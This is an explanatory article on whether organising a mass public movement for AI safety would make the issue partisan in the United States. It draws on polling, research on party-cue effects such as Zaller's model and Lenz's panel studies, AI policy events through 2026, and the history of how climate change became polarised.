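# The risk that a mass movement would make AI safety a partisan issue

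## The dispute and its background

AI safety is the effort, including proposed rules, to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as the loss of human control over it. In the United States its advocates have mostly worked out of public view, as researchers inside AI companies, as officials, or as think-tank staff lobbying for caution. Since about 2023 some of them have also wanted to organise large numbers of ordinary people to vote, protest or give money over the issue. Others warn that such a movement would tie AI safety to one party, in practice the Democrats, and provoke lasting opposition from the Republicans, as happened with climate change.

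People who want a mass movement often also fear that AI safety will become partisan. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organising director at the campaign group PauseAI US, says polarization like that over climate change is something to avoid "at all costs". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether organising the public makes a partisan split more likely, and whether a split would be as damaging as feared.

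### The worry as a chain of claims

The warning usually comes as a single prediction, but it contains five claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. A mass movement raises the salience of AI safety, meaning how much the issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it.
2. One party sees votes in the issue and adopts the cause.
3. The other party's leaders come out against it, at least partly because their opponents are for it.
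4. The voters who support those leaders follow them.
5. Policy stalls, or the next administration reverses it.

Polls can show whether AI has moved up voters' list of concerns. Votes in Congress and party platforms show who has taken up the cause, and experiments can show whether people change their answers when they learn where their leaders stand. The claim about leaders' motives is harder to test, because Republican leaders have reasons to resist AI rules that are unrelated to protesters, including a general dislike of regulation and the rivalry with China. If they would have opposed the rules anyway, a movement does the cause little harm in this respect. A funder deciding whether to pay for organisers needs to know how much a movement would change the odds of a partisan split, which may be quite different from how high those odds already are.

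The counterclaim is that concern about AI crosses party lines and is unusually stable, which would make it hard for party leaders to divide voters over it. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported an April 2025 survey in which majorities of both parties wanted strict government regulation of AI. Party made no significant difference after they controlled for race, education, income, ideology and other traits. This second result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for one removes much of the other's effect.

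Showing that Republicans and Democrats agree is easier than showing that their agreement is stable, and at least one opinion series suggests it is not. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024 but had moved far apart by May 2026. This split may not extend to regulation, since a Republican can think well of the companies and still want rules for them.

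### Who argues what

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that broader anti-corporate and anti-technology causes would take over an AI safety movement, and that the movement's existence would make real public support look like astroturfing (paid or centrally organised activity passed off as spontaneous). Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that allying with wider anti-AI groups would swamp the cause with people who misunderstand the problem.

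On the other side, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, thinks that many technical and policy people underrate the public's ability to follow a complex subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for starting with ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, which connect to the less familiar worry about losing control of AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, posting as garrison (2026), went furthest. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, he argued that when a partisan embraces a popular issue, the partisan looks better and the issue looks no worse.

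These writers only partly contradict each other. Leicht worries mainly about credibility and about who controls the message, and he raises partisanship indirectly, through the other causes that might attach themselves to the movement. Lovely limits his claim to issues as salient and popular as he believes AI regulation had become by November 2026, and he agrees that a more hostile right would be bad.

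### Gaps, cues and ownership

The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer, depends heavily on the question. In the survey by Eichen and colleagues, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, a gap of 12 points. A few months later, the University of Maryland asked about a narrower proposal, a government test for AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring. Support was 3 points higher among Republicans, according to GovTech's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*.

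Polarization occurs when the two parties' supporters or leaders move towards opposed positions on an issue, as when the gap between their supporters grows from 2 points to 12. A single poll that finds a 12-point gap cannot establish polarization, because the gap may have been the same size for a decade.

An elite cue is a signal by which a politician or other prominent figure shows supporters which position their side holds. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) includes an example. After New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a moratorium order in the fight over data centers, a White House official told the outlet that "Democrats want to stifle innovation". A Republican could infer from this which side to take while learning very little about data centers. But supporters do not always follow such cues. Activists with ties to the Tea Party, the conservative grassroots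 movement of the Obama years, were protesting against data centers at the time and telling Republicans to stop ignoring the issue.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better or cares more about it. Republicans have usually owned crime, and Democrats health care. One party's ownership of an issue does not necessarily turn the other party against the goal itself. Democrats also want less crime, for example. Predicting that Democrats will own AI safety is therefore different from predicting that Republicans will be hostile to it.

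Party leaders can be divided on an issue even when their voters agree, and something like that seems to have happened with AI. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills in 2026. Mathur classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive towards AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical, at a time when voters of both parties mostly opposed data centers near them. Mathur admits that the sorting was subjective, and a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after Mathur asked members to check their labels. Being positive towards AI also doesn't mean opposing safety rules, and none of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation.

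Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarization, and it can be strong even among people who agree on policy. It matters to the dispute because it is much of the reason party cues sway opinion. Someone who strongly dislikes Democrats may support a testing rule less after hearing that Democrats want it.

### Why one party's opposition is costly

In many parliamentary systems, a party that wins an election can pass its programme without the opposition's support, but a US party rarely can. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A bill that passes both chambers then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Forty-one senators, a House majority or, nearly always, a president can therefore stop a federal AI law.

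The main exception is budget bills, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The rules largely limit these bills to taxing and spending, so a requirement that companies test their models before release would probably not qualify.

Presidents can also act without Congress by issuing executive orders, which direct federal agencies. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, but repealing a statute normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, just as passing one does. Advocates with support in only one party can therefore hope for orders that last as long as that party holds the White House, but they usually need votes from both parties to pass a law that will outlast a change of president.

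In many states, one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, so it can pass AI laws without the other party's support. This is why so much of the national fight has been about preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

The president's role is the most pressing concern for advocates at the end of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe the November elections as a success for Democrats and for supporters of AI regulation. But Donald Trump has two years left in office, and overriding his veto would take many Republican votes.

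### AI in party politics, 2017 to 2026

AI was at first an unusually nonpartisan issue. Both chambers of Congress had formed AI caucuses by 2019, and state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced how several AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation in both parties, but only about 2% of the legislators they wrote to took part, so the case studies are stronger evidence than the survey.

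They also suspected that some of the agreement between the parties was shallow. Both could accept mild measures such as disclosure and consent. Republicans may have done so because these measures placed little burden on business, and Democrats because they could get nothing stronger or hoped to build on them later. Such agreement may not survive proposals that impose substantial burdens, as most of what AI safety advocates want would.

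In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Transformer counts the order among the results of the insiders' approach, and no mass movement backed it. The Republican platform of July 2024 nevertheless promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The episode counts against the chain of claims, because a safety measure became partisan without anyone having organised the public. But it is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety itself, because Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time.

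Republicans and Democrats in Congress were still cooperating on AI. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which produced 85 recommendations. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that all 24 members signed them.

The best-known show of bipartisan unity came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision restricting state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill, hours before passing the bill. House Republicans had written the provision as a ten-year moratorium. The bill needed no Democratic votes because it was moving through reconciliation. Under the Senate's version, a state that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. State attorneys general and legislators of both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors.

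Leicht credits the result to grassroots opposition that reached senators through the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. He thinks the opposition worked because nobody could dismiss it as manufactured. The tally probably overstates the consensus. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that the moratorium would fail. The senators were also voting to let states regulate, which a conservative can support for the sake of states' rights without wanting any particular safety rule.

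The administration then pursued the same aim by other means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the possibility that states would lose federal funds if they enforced their AI rules. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot strike down a state statute, so this one told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they judged too onerous. But around June 2026 he signed another order that added some federal oversight of AI companies, which suggests that Republican opposition is not fixed.

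The sharpest clash so far came in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports the replies from the next day. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", acknowledged that "we can put guardrails", and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the alarm. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that hurried regulation would mean losing the race to China. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop pretending they needed permission.

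Democratic leaders took the opposite position within days. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). By 17 September, 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026).

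The leaders were therefore dividing along party lines over a warning from company executives. An online campaign against AI safety followed. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence operation for left-wing or globalist ends. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the accusation, and wrote on 25 September that it had already persuaded several politicians and the White House.

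## How voters take positions from party leaders

The September 2026 disagreement between Republican and Democratic leaders threatens Republican voters' support for AI safety only if those voters take their views on it from their leaders. Political scientists have studied this influence for decades, mostly on other issues, and broadly agree that leaders can change their supporters' views. They are less sure how much, for how long and under what conditions, and the warning that a mass movement would make AI safety partisan depends on those details.

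### Zaller's model of opinion

The most influential account is in John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller thought that most people have a loose collection of considerations about most policies rather than a fixed opinion. These considerations are reasons that might incline them one way or the other, and many of them conflict. Wikisum's *Zaller and Feldman*, a summary of an article by Zaller and Stanley Feldman, lists this ambivalence as the theory's first assumption.

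A politician's message must meet two conditions before it can add to a person's collection of considerations. The first is that the person receives it, which means both coming across it and understanding it. Zaller writes, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, that reception becomes more likely as a person's "level of cognitive engagement with an issue" rises. People who follow a subject closely will hear what the Speaker of the House said about it, but most others won't.

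The person must then accept or reject the message. Zaller held that people resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. His axiom, as quoted in Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*, requires them to have "the contextual information necessary to perceive a relationship" between the message and their leanings. An elite cue supplies that information. A Republican who knows that a testing rule is a Democratic project has a reason to discount the case for it, while an equally conservative Republican who has never heard whose idea it was may find the same case persuasive.

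When a pollster asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind, and whatever they thought about recently comes to mind most easily. Their answer can therefore change because a leader's remark was in that morning's news, even if the considerations they hold have hardly changed. One poll is not enough to distinguish this from a lasting change of mind.

For a single message, the first two steps give a formula:

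chance of opinion change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance given reception

Paying attention to politics makes a voter more likely to receive a message from the other party but less likely to accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that an inattentive voter has a 20% chance of receiving such a message and, if they receive it, a 40% chance of accepting it. A very attentive voter has an 80% chance of receiving it but, knowing where it comes from, only a 10% chance of accepting it. Both end up with an 8% chance of changing their minds. A voter in between, with chances of 50% and 30%, has a 15% chance. In this model, then, people who pay a moderate amount of attention are the easiest for the other party to convert.

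### A worked example of agreement and division

The numbers in this example are also illustrative. If no leader had mentioned a new proposal, half of each party's voters would support it and half would oppose it. Attentive voters have an 80% chance of receiving any leader's message about it, and inattentive voters have a 20% chance. Everyone who receives a message from their own party's leaders has a 50% chance of accepting it. If the message comes from the other party's leaders, attentive voters who receive it have a 10% chance of accepting it, and inattentive voters have a 40% chance because they often don't realise which side it comes from.

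If the leaders of both parties favour the proposal, attentive voters who opposed it have a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of switching to support it. Half of attentive voters opposed it, so support among them rises by 20 points, to 70%, in both parties. Inattentive opponents have only a 10% chance of switching, so support among inattentive voters rises to 55%.

Now suppose that Democratic leaders favour the proposal and Republican leaders oppose it, equally loudly. The favourable message still persuades 40% of the attentive Democrats who were against the proposal, which adds 20 points to support among attentive Democrats. The opposing message persuades 8% (0.8 × 0.1) of those who were in favour, which subtracts 4 points. Support ends up at 66% among attentive Democrats and, by the same arithmetic in reverse, 34% among attentive Republicans.

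| Support for the proposal (illustrative) | Leaders of both parties in favour | Democratic leaders in favour, Republican leaders against |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrats | 70% | 66% |
| Attentive Republicans | 70% | 34% |
| Inattentive Democrats | 55% | 51% |
| Inattentive Republicans | 55% | 49% |

When leaders split, the partisan gap is 32 points among attentive voters and 2 points among inattentive ones. When leaders agree, there is no gap in either group, and attentive voters are more favourable than inattentive ones. In a 1992 book, Zaller called the first pattern the polarization effect and the second the mainstream effect. The best-known example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when the leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, support was highest among Americans who followed politics closely, whether they were hawks or doves by inclination. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and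 so had attentive hawks and doves, while inattentive hawks and doves still gave fairly similar answers.

One party's leaders may campaign harder than the other's. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing flows of messages. The result depends on "the relative intensities of the opposing messages", a phrase of Zaller's quoted in *The RAS Model*, a paper testing the theory. In the example, suppose Democratic leaders campaign for the proposal and Republican leaders say nothing. Support then reaches 70% among attentive Democrats and 54% among attentive Republicans. This 16-point gap is half the gap when Republican leaders campaign against the proposal, and Republican support rises slightly instead of falling.

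A mass movement that gets AI safety into the news leads more voters to pay attention to it. If the leaders of both parties favour safety rules, the extra attention should raise support among everyone. If the leaders openly disagree along party lines, the same attention should divide voters, because more Republicans will learn that their leaders oppose the rules. Under this model, the same conduct by the movement can help or hurt its cause, depending on the positions party leaders take.

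### Do voters follow leaders or choose them?

A poll showing that Republican voters agree with Republican leaders is weak evidence that the voters took their view from the leaders. The voters may have picked the party because they already agreed with it. To tell which happened, researchers need a panel study, which interviews the same people more than once.

Gabriel Lenz used such studies in a 2009 article and then in the book *Follow the Leader?* (2012). Ideally, an issue would suddenly become prominent between two rounds of interviews. If voters choose leaders by policy, their early views on the issue should predict who switches candidate once it becomes prominent. If they instead adopt their leader's positions, their early choice of candidate should predict who changes their mind about the policy.

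The 2000 presidential election is one of Lenz's clearest cases. George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, Al Gore opposed the idea, and the subject came to dominate the late campaign. By the end, people's views on it matched their choice of candidate more closely than before. Lenz found that many had learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. Few had changed their vote to suit their view of the policy, which is how earlier scholars would have explained the closer match. Lenz's 2009 article reanalysed four cases in which voters had supposedly acted on a newly prominent issue, and found that learning the candidates' positions and then following them was a better explanation.

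Zaller later counted Lenz's book among the most persuasive evidence that leaders influence opinion. However, Lenz also found that voters do judge politicians by their performance, for example on the economy. Because this was a panel study rather than an experiment, the people who learned a candidate's position during the campaign were not randomly selected. They will also have heard arguments that might have persuaded them regardless of who made them. Still, the pattern fits Zaller's model well. In both accounts, voters change their views when they learn where the leaders stand, and prominence matters largely because it spreads that knowledge.

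### Experiments that assign the cue

An experiment can establish whether a leader's cue changes voters' positions by choosing at random who hears it. But a leader usually takes the position that the party's supporters would have favoured anyway, so loyalty to the party and belief in its principles predict the same answers. Researchers could separate the two by studying cues from Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues.

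In an experiment at about the start of Trump's first term, Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, asked people about policies such as the minimum wage. Some participants read that Trump supported the liberal position, some read that he supported the conservative one, and others saw no mention of him. Trump had made real statements in support of both positions. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held, although people who put principle first should have ignored the liberal cue or moved away from it. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

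The least knowledgeable participants followed the cue most in Barber and Pope's experiment, whereas in Zaller's model attentive people are the ones who divide when leaders do. The results differ because Barber and Pope showed the cue to every participant, so nearly all of them received it and they differed only in whether they accepted it. People who know little have fewer considerations of their own to weigh against a cue, but outside an experiment many of them would never have heard it. Survey experiments therefore probably overstate leaders' influence on inattentive voters, at least until an issue is so prominent that nobody can miss it.

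How polarized the parties are affects whether people's opinions follow arguments or party cues. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested this with oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on the legal status of immigrants who came to the United States as children. Participants read arguments that the researchers had chosen as strong or weak. Some also learned which way each party leaned. The researchers told one group that the parties were close together, with members of each on both sides, and another that the parties were far apart and internally united. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), who later ran the same experiment on language models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, report that the original had 26 versions and that participants rated their support on a scale from 1 to 7.

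When the parties seemed close together, people tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their party's leaning. When the parties seemed far apart and united, people took their party's side and the strength of the arguments mattered much less. They were also more confident in the opinions they formed. This is discouraging for a cause that relies on the quality of its arguments, but the experiment also suggests that a party leaning against a policy does limited damage while some of its members visibly support it.

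The polling firm Public First ran a more recent experiment for Politico with 2,051 US adults on 18–21 October 2025, and Politico published the results on 8 November. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical bills. According to Newsmax (2025), the bills listed only their measurable effects on things such as taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and who supported or opposed them. The researchers varied these details at random so they could work out how large a tax rise would cancel out an endorsement.

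The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 if Republican lawmakers alone backed it. The typical Trump supporter would also turn down a tax cut if Trump and the Republicans opposed it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). Kamala Harris's voters would pay nearly as much, $61 a month, for a bill that Democrats backed. Newsmax presented the results as evidence that Trump's supporters are much more committed than their opponents, but it compared the $65 with a different measure, the $33 monthly tax cut that Harris's voters would need before they supported one of Trump's bills.

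The sums are best read as an upper limit, because nobody actually had to pay and the bills had no substance. The endorsement was therefore the main clue to what else a bill might do, and a Trump voter could reasonably suppose that a bill with Trump's support had other merits. Comparing $65 with $27 is more useful than either figure alone, because the same artificial conditions applied to both. The comparison suggests that Trump's position counts for more than twice as much with his voters as that of Republicans in Congress.

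How far Republicans still follow Trump depends on how many of them approve of him. An Ipsos (2026) survey on 6–9 November, just after the midterm elections, found that 77% of Republicans approved of the president's performance, but only 32% approved strongly and 23% disapproved. Approval also varied by subject, from 81% on immigration to 46% on inflation and rising prices. Barber and Pope found that approval of Trump makes people more likely to follow him, so a substantial minority of Republicans should now be fairly hard for him to persuade.

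### Weaker effects in more realistic tests

In most cue experiments, people read a sentence or two about a policy and are told plainly which side each party is on. News reports describe the policy at greater length, and mention the parties' positions in passing or leave them unclear. To find out how much this matters, Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues* (2025), made two versions of 70 published articles about political proposals, one with the party cues and one without. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions about the policies. Poliscidata's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* attributes the contrast with earlier experiments to the detail in real articles and the subtlety of their cues.

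This is the best reason to doubt that one hostile quote from a politician will change the minds of a party's voters, but it is weaker evidence about leaders' influence over months or years. Such an experiment measures the effect of one further exposure to the parties' positions. Participants who already knew where the parties stood on a proposal would learn nothing from reading it again in the article, and might have changed their own position long before the experiment. On a familiar issue, the experiment can therefore show almost no effect even if leaders did much to shape opinion earlier.

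Skytte's articles combined more information with fainter party cues, and either could have weakened the cues' effect. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the effect of information separately from that of mental effort. Political scientists have long described party cues as shortcuts for people who lack the facts or the inclination to think a policy through, but earlier tests of this had given mixed results. In two large experiments with American adults, giving people facts about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* concludes that knowledge helps voters get beyond "reflexive loyalty".

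Older experiments that Pate and colleagues summarise are partly consistent with this. In one, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook described a 2007 energy law to participants and asked for their opinions. Telling participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation made them agree with their party more, but asking them to justify their opinions made no difference. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman on fracking and carbon nanotubes, scientific information raised support for the technologies and politicised information lowered it, but warnings, corrections and requests to be accurate all helped to restore it. Appeals to think carefully thus seem to work only in some settings, whereas facts about the subject have worked more often.

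Whether voters follow their party also depends on why they think it took a position. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, ran three survey experiments in which some participants learned that their party had adopted a position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. These participants followed the party significantly less than those who saw only the endorsement. Supporters apparently treat an endorsement as trusted advice, and discount it if they suspect that someone paid for it.

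Whether a cue's effect lasts also matters. If a leader's remark only comes to mind during the survey, as in the last step of Zaller's model, its influence should vanish within hours. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, showed people the positions of Barack Obama and Trump on five issues and asked for their opinions again three days later. The issues included two fairly obscure or technical ones, sales tax on online purchases and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve, as well as foreign aid, pensions for retired government workers and single-payer health care.

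The cues at first moved participants' opinions towards their own party by 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average). Three days later the effect was 0.13, according to the appendix, *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment*. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first effect would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile, and the second to about the 55th. To check whether people were just repeating their first answers, the researchers asked some participants for their opinions only at the follow-up. The effect was no smaller in this group, so about half of the initial influence seems to have been real learning. It is unclear from the experiment how much would remain after a month. But participants saw each cue only once, and a party leader who cares about an issue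 will repeat the message.

### When leaders of both parties give the same warning

Warnings about China, like those about AI, concern a danger that most voters cannot assess for themselves. In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick showed Americans a summary of an intelligence assessment of foreign threats and attributed it either to the Trump administration or to nonpartisan experts. The Trump label seemed to push Democrats and Republicans further apart on policy towards China.

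Researchers repeated and extended the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. One group read nothing. The others read the same warning about China's military, spying and trade practices, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Everyone then rated four policies: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China and financial support for strategic industries.

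The warnings moved supporters of both parties in the same direction, whoever delivered them. All 24 estimates, one for each combination of party, messenger and policy, were positive, including those for Republicans who heard from Biden and Democrats who heard from Trump. Trump's warning may have slightly widened the gap between the parties on military spending, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Biden's warning narrowed the gap on scientific exchange, because Democrats, who had been less supportive of limits, moved more. Neither party's supporters came to like the other party better.

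The researchers think their results differ from Myrick's because a consensus had formed in between. By 2023 both Democrats and Republicans were more worried about China than in 2019, and a warning that nobody disputes gives people little reason to think about which party it came from. This is evidence that a cue from the other party need not backfire. But the experiment tested only the situation in the middle column of the worked example, where leaders agree, and the result is what Zaller's model would predict. No Republican leader told participants that Biden's warning was exaggerated. Participants also read a warning, not an endorsement of the four policies, so they were free to draw their own conclusions about what to do.

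### When to expect strong effects

Party leaders influence voters' opinions most when an issue is new. Voters then have few considerations of their own to weigh against a leader's cue, and many do not yet know where the parties stand, so a cue gives them new information. Once nearly everyone knows the parties' positions, another cue has little effect. The partisan gap may already be wide by then, so a weak effect in an experiment does not show that the issue is safe from polarization.

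The newness of an issue has little effect unless the parties are clearly divided on it. The risk is greatest when a party is united and loudly opposes the other party's position, because its supporters then discount even strong arguments. A few prominent dissenters can weaken this effect considerably. For Republican voters in 2026, Trump's position probably matters more than that of the party's congressional leaders, and a split between him and them would give those voters a much less certain cue than a united front.

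Cues from party leaders are more likely to have weak effects when people know what a policy would do, when they suspect that lobbyists or donors dictated their party's position, or when leaders of both parties have already acknowledged the danger. The same is true when voters encounter these cues only occasionally, in the middle of a detailed news report. A public campaign could give voters facts that make them less dependent on their leaders, but by making the issue prominent, it could also give leaders a reason to state their positions more often and more clearly.

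AI safety partly fits the description of an issue on which cues from party leaders strongly influence voters. It is new to most voters and technical enough that few can judge the proposals unaided, so opinions about particular rules are probably weakly held. It is much less certain that Republican leaders will be united, because the president talks of winning the AI race while some Republicans in Congress want some regulation. The experiments therefore support the claim that voters follow their leaders, but they imply that a partisan split among voters would depend mainly on what Republican leaders do. They provide almost no evidence about whether a movement would push those leaders into opposition.

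## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

People who warn against a mass movement for AI safety usually cite climate change as the precedent. Leaders of both US parties supported action on climate change in the 1980s, but it now divides Republicans and Democrats more than almost any other issue. Unlike the experiments on party cues, its history can show which leaders moved first and how much organised members of the public contributed.

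### Agreement in the 1980s

In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the country spent too little on the environment, according to the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll. Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. The figures appear in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, part of a 2024 report by Jeffrey Heninger for the research group AI Impacts.

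Republican leaders supported environmental measures too. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising less regulation, yet his administration backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Reagan called it "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously. His administration also did much to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science. His Republican successor, George H. W. Bush, supported the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate approved without even a roll-call vote.

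### Alliances, an energy tax and Kyoto

In AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger traces the partisan split to alliances that formed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats in Congress, above all Al Gore. Gore had taken classes as a student from one of the first scientists to study global warming, and he later led House hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research.

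Environmental groups paid only occasional attention to climate change until 1988, when, during a summer of drought, heat waves and fires, the NASA scientist James Hansen said he was "99 percent certain" that the greenhouse effect had arrived. They then made it a main cause, partly because their existing aims of protecting forests, saving energy and reducing air pollution could all count as ways to cut emissions. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, said that advocates should "try to ride the global warming issue", since saving energy would be right even if the theory was wrong. People who suspected that the science was a pretext for policies Democrats already wanted could quote him as proof.

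Opponents were organising at about the same time. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Fossil fuel companies had not previously favoured Republicans strongly. The Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, began publishing sceptical work on climate science in 1991, but most other conservative think tanks took no public position until 1996 or 1997.

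In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and they won endorsements from the Sierra Club and other environmental groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics. The new administration soon proposed the BTU tax, a tax on energy measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, although neither emits much carbon dioxide. To win votes, the administration exempted particular industries, which led others to ask for their own exemptions. Congress passed a much weaker tax on gasoline instead.

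Supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans under Newt Gingrich, a former Sierra Club member, won the House for the first time in 40 years. The tax was one of several causes of the Republican victory, along with a ban on assault weapons and Gingrich's decision to run a national campaign. Congress then held fewer hearings on climate change, and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists.

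As late as 1997, Republican and Democratic senators voted unanimously for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited the emissions of developed countries but not those of developing ones. That December, Vice President Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations over such a treaty. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority.

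In autumn 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, and news coverage of the climate rose sharply. *American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998) compared national surveys from just before and just after the campaign. In both, most Americans believed that global warming was real, harmful and worth fighting, and the totals hardly changed. But strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. The study had no comparison group that missed the coverage, so it cannot separate the campaign's effect from that of the sceptics' response to it. Still, the surveys were only a few months apart, so slower causes, such as a change in who belonged to each party, are unlikely to explain much of the shift.

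### How far voters moved, and when

Gallup has asked some of the same questions about global warming since the late 1990s. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* (2026) reports the latest answers, from March 2026. The 1997 and 2008 figures come from the sociologist Riley Dunlap's analysis of Gallup polls.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
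| Warming is due more to human activity than to natural changes | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Warming will pose a serious threat to me in my lifetime | 1997 | 36% | 21% | 15 points |
| | 2008 | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| | 2026 | 68% | 12% | 56 points |

Republicans were more likely to feel threatened by global warming in 2008 than in 1997, despite the Kyoto dispute and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) in between. The gap between the parties on this question grew by 6 points in those 11 years and by 35 points in the next 18. The parties split earlier on environmental spending. Republican support for increasing it fell steeply through the 1990s, although some of this probably reflected a wider turn against government spending. The alliances of the early 1990s may therefore have started the division, but much of it developed long afterwards,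 and later decisions could have slowed it.

Since then the gap has been wide and stable. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 and found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about the climate. The difference has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked this question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

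### The argument that alliances caused the split

Heninger argues that climate change became partisan because of the allies particular people chose, and that nothing about the issue or the parties made this inevitable. Environmentalists accepted Al Gore's help and did not seriously look for an equally prominent Republican. Their Democratic allies then proposed two badly designed policies, the BTU tax and the Kyoto Protocol, which gave Republicans something unpopular to oppose. Meanwhile, fossil fuel companies allied with conservative think tanks, many of which environmentalists might still have won over in the early 1990s.

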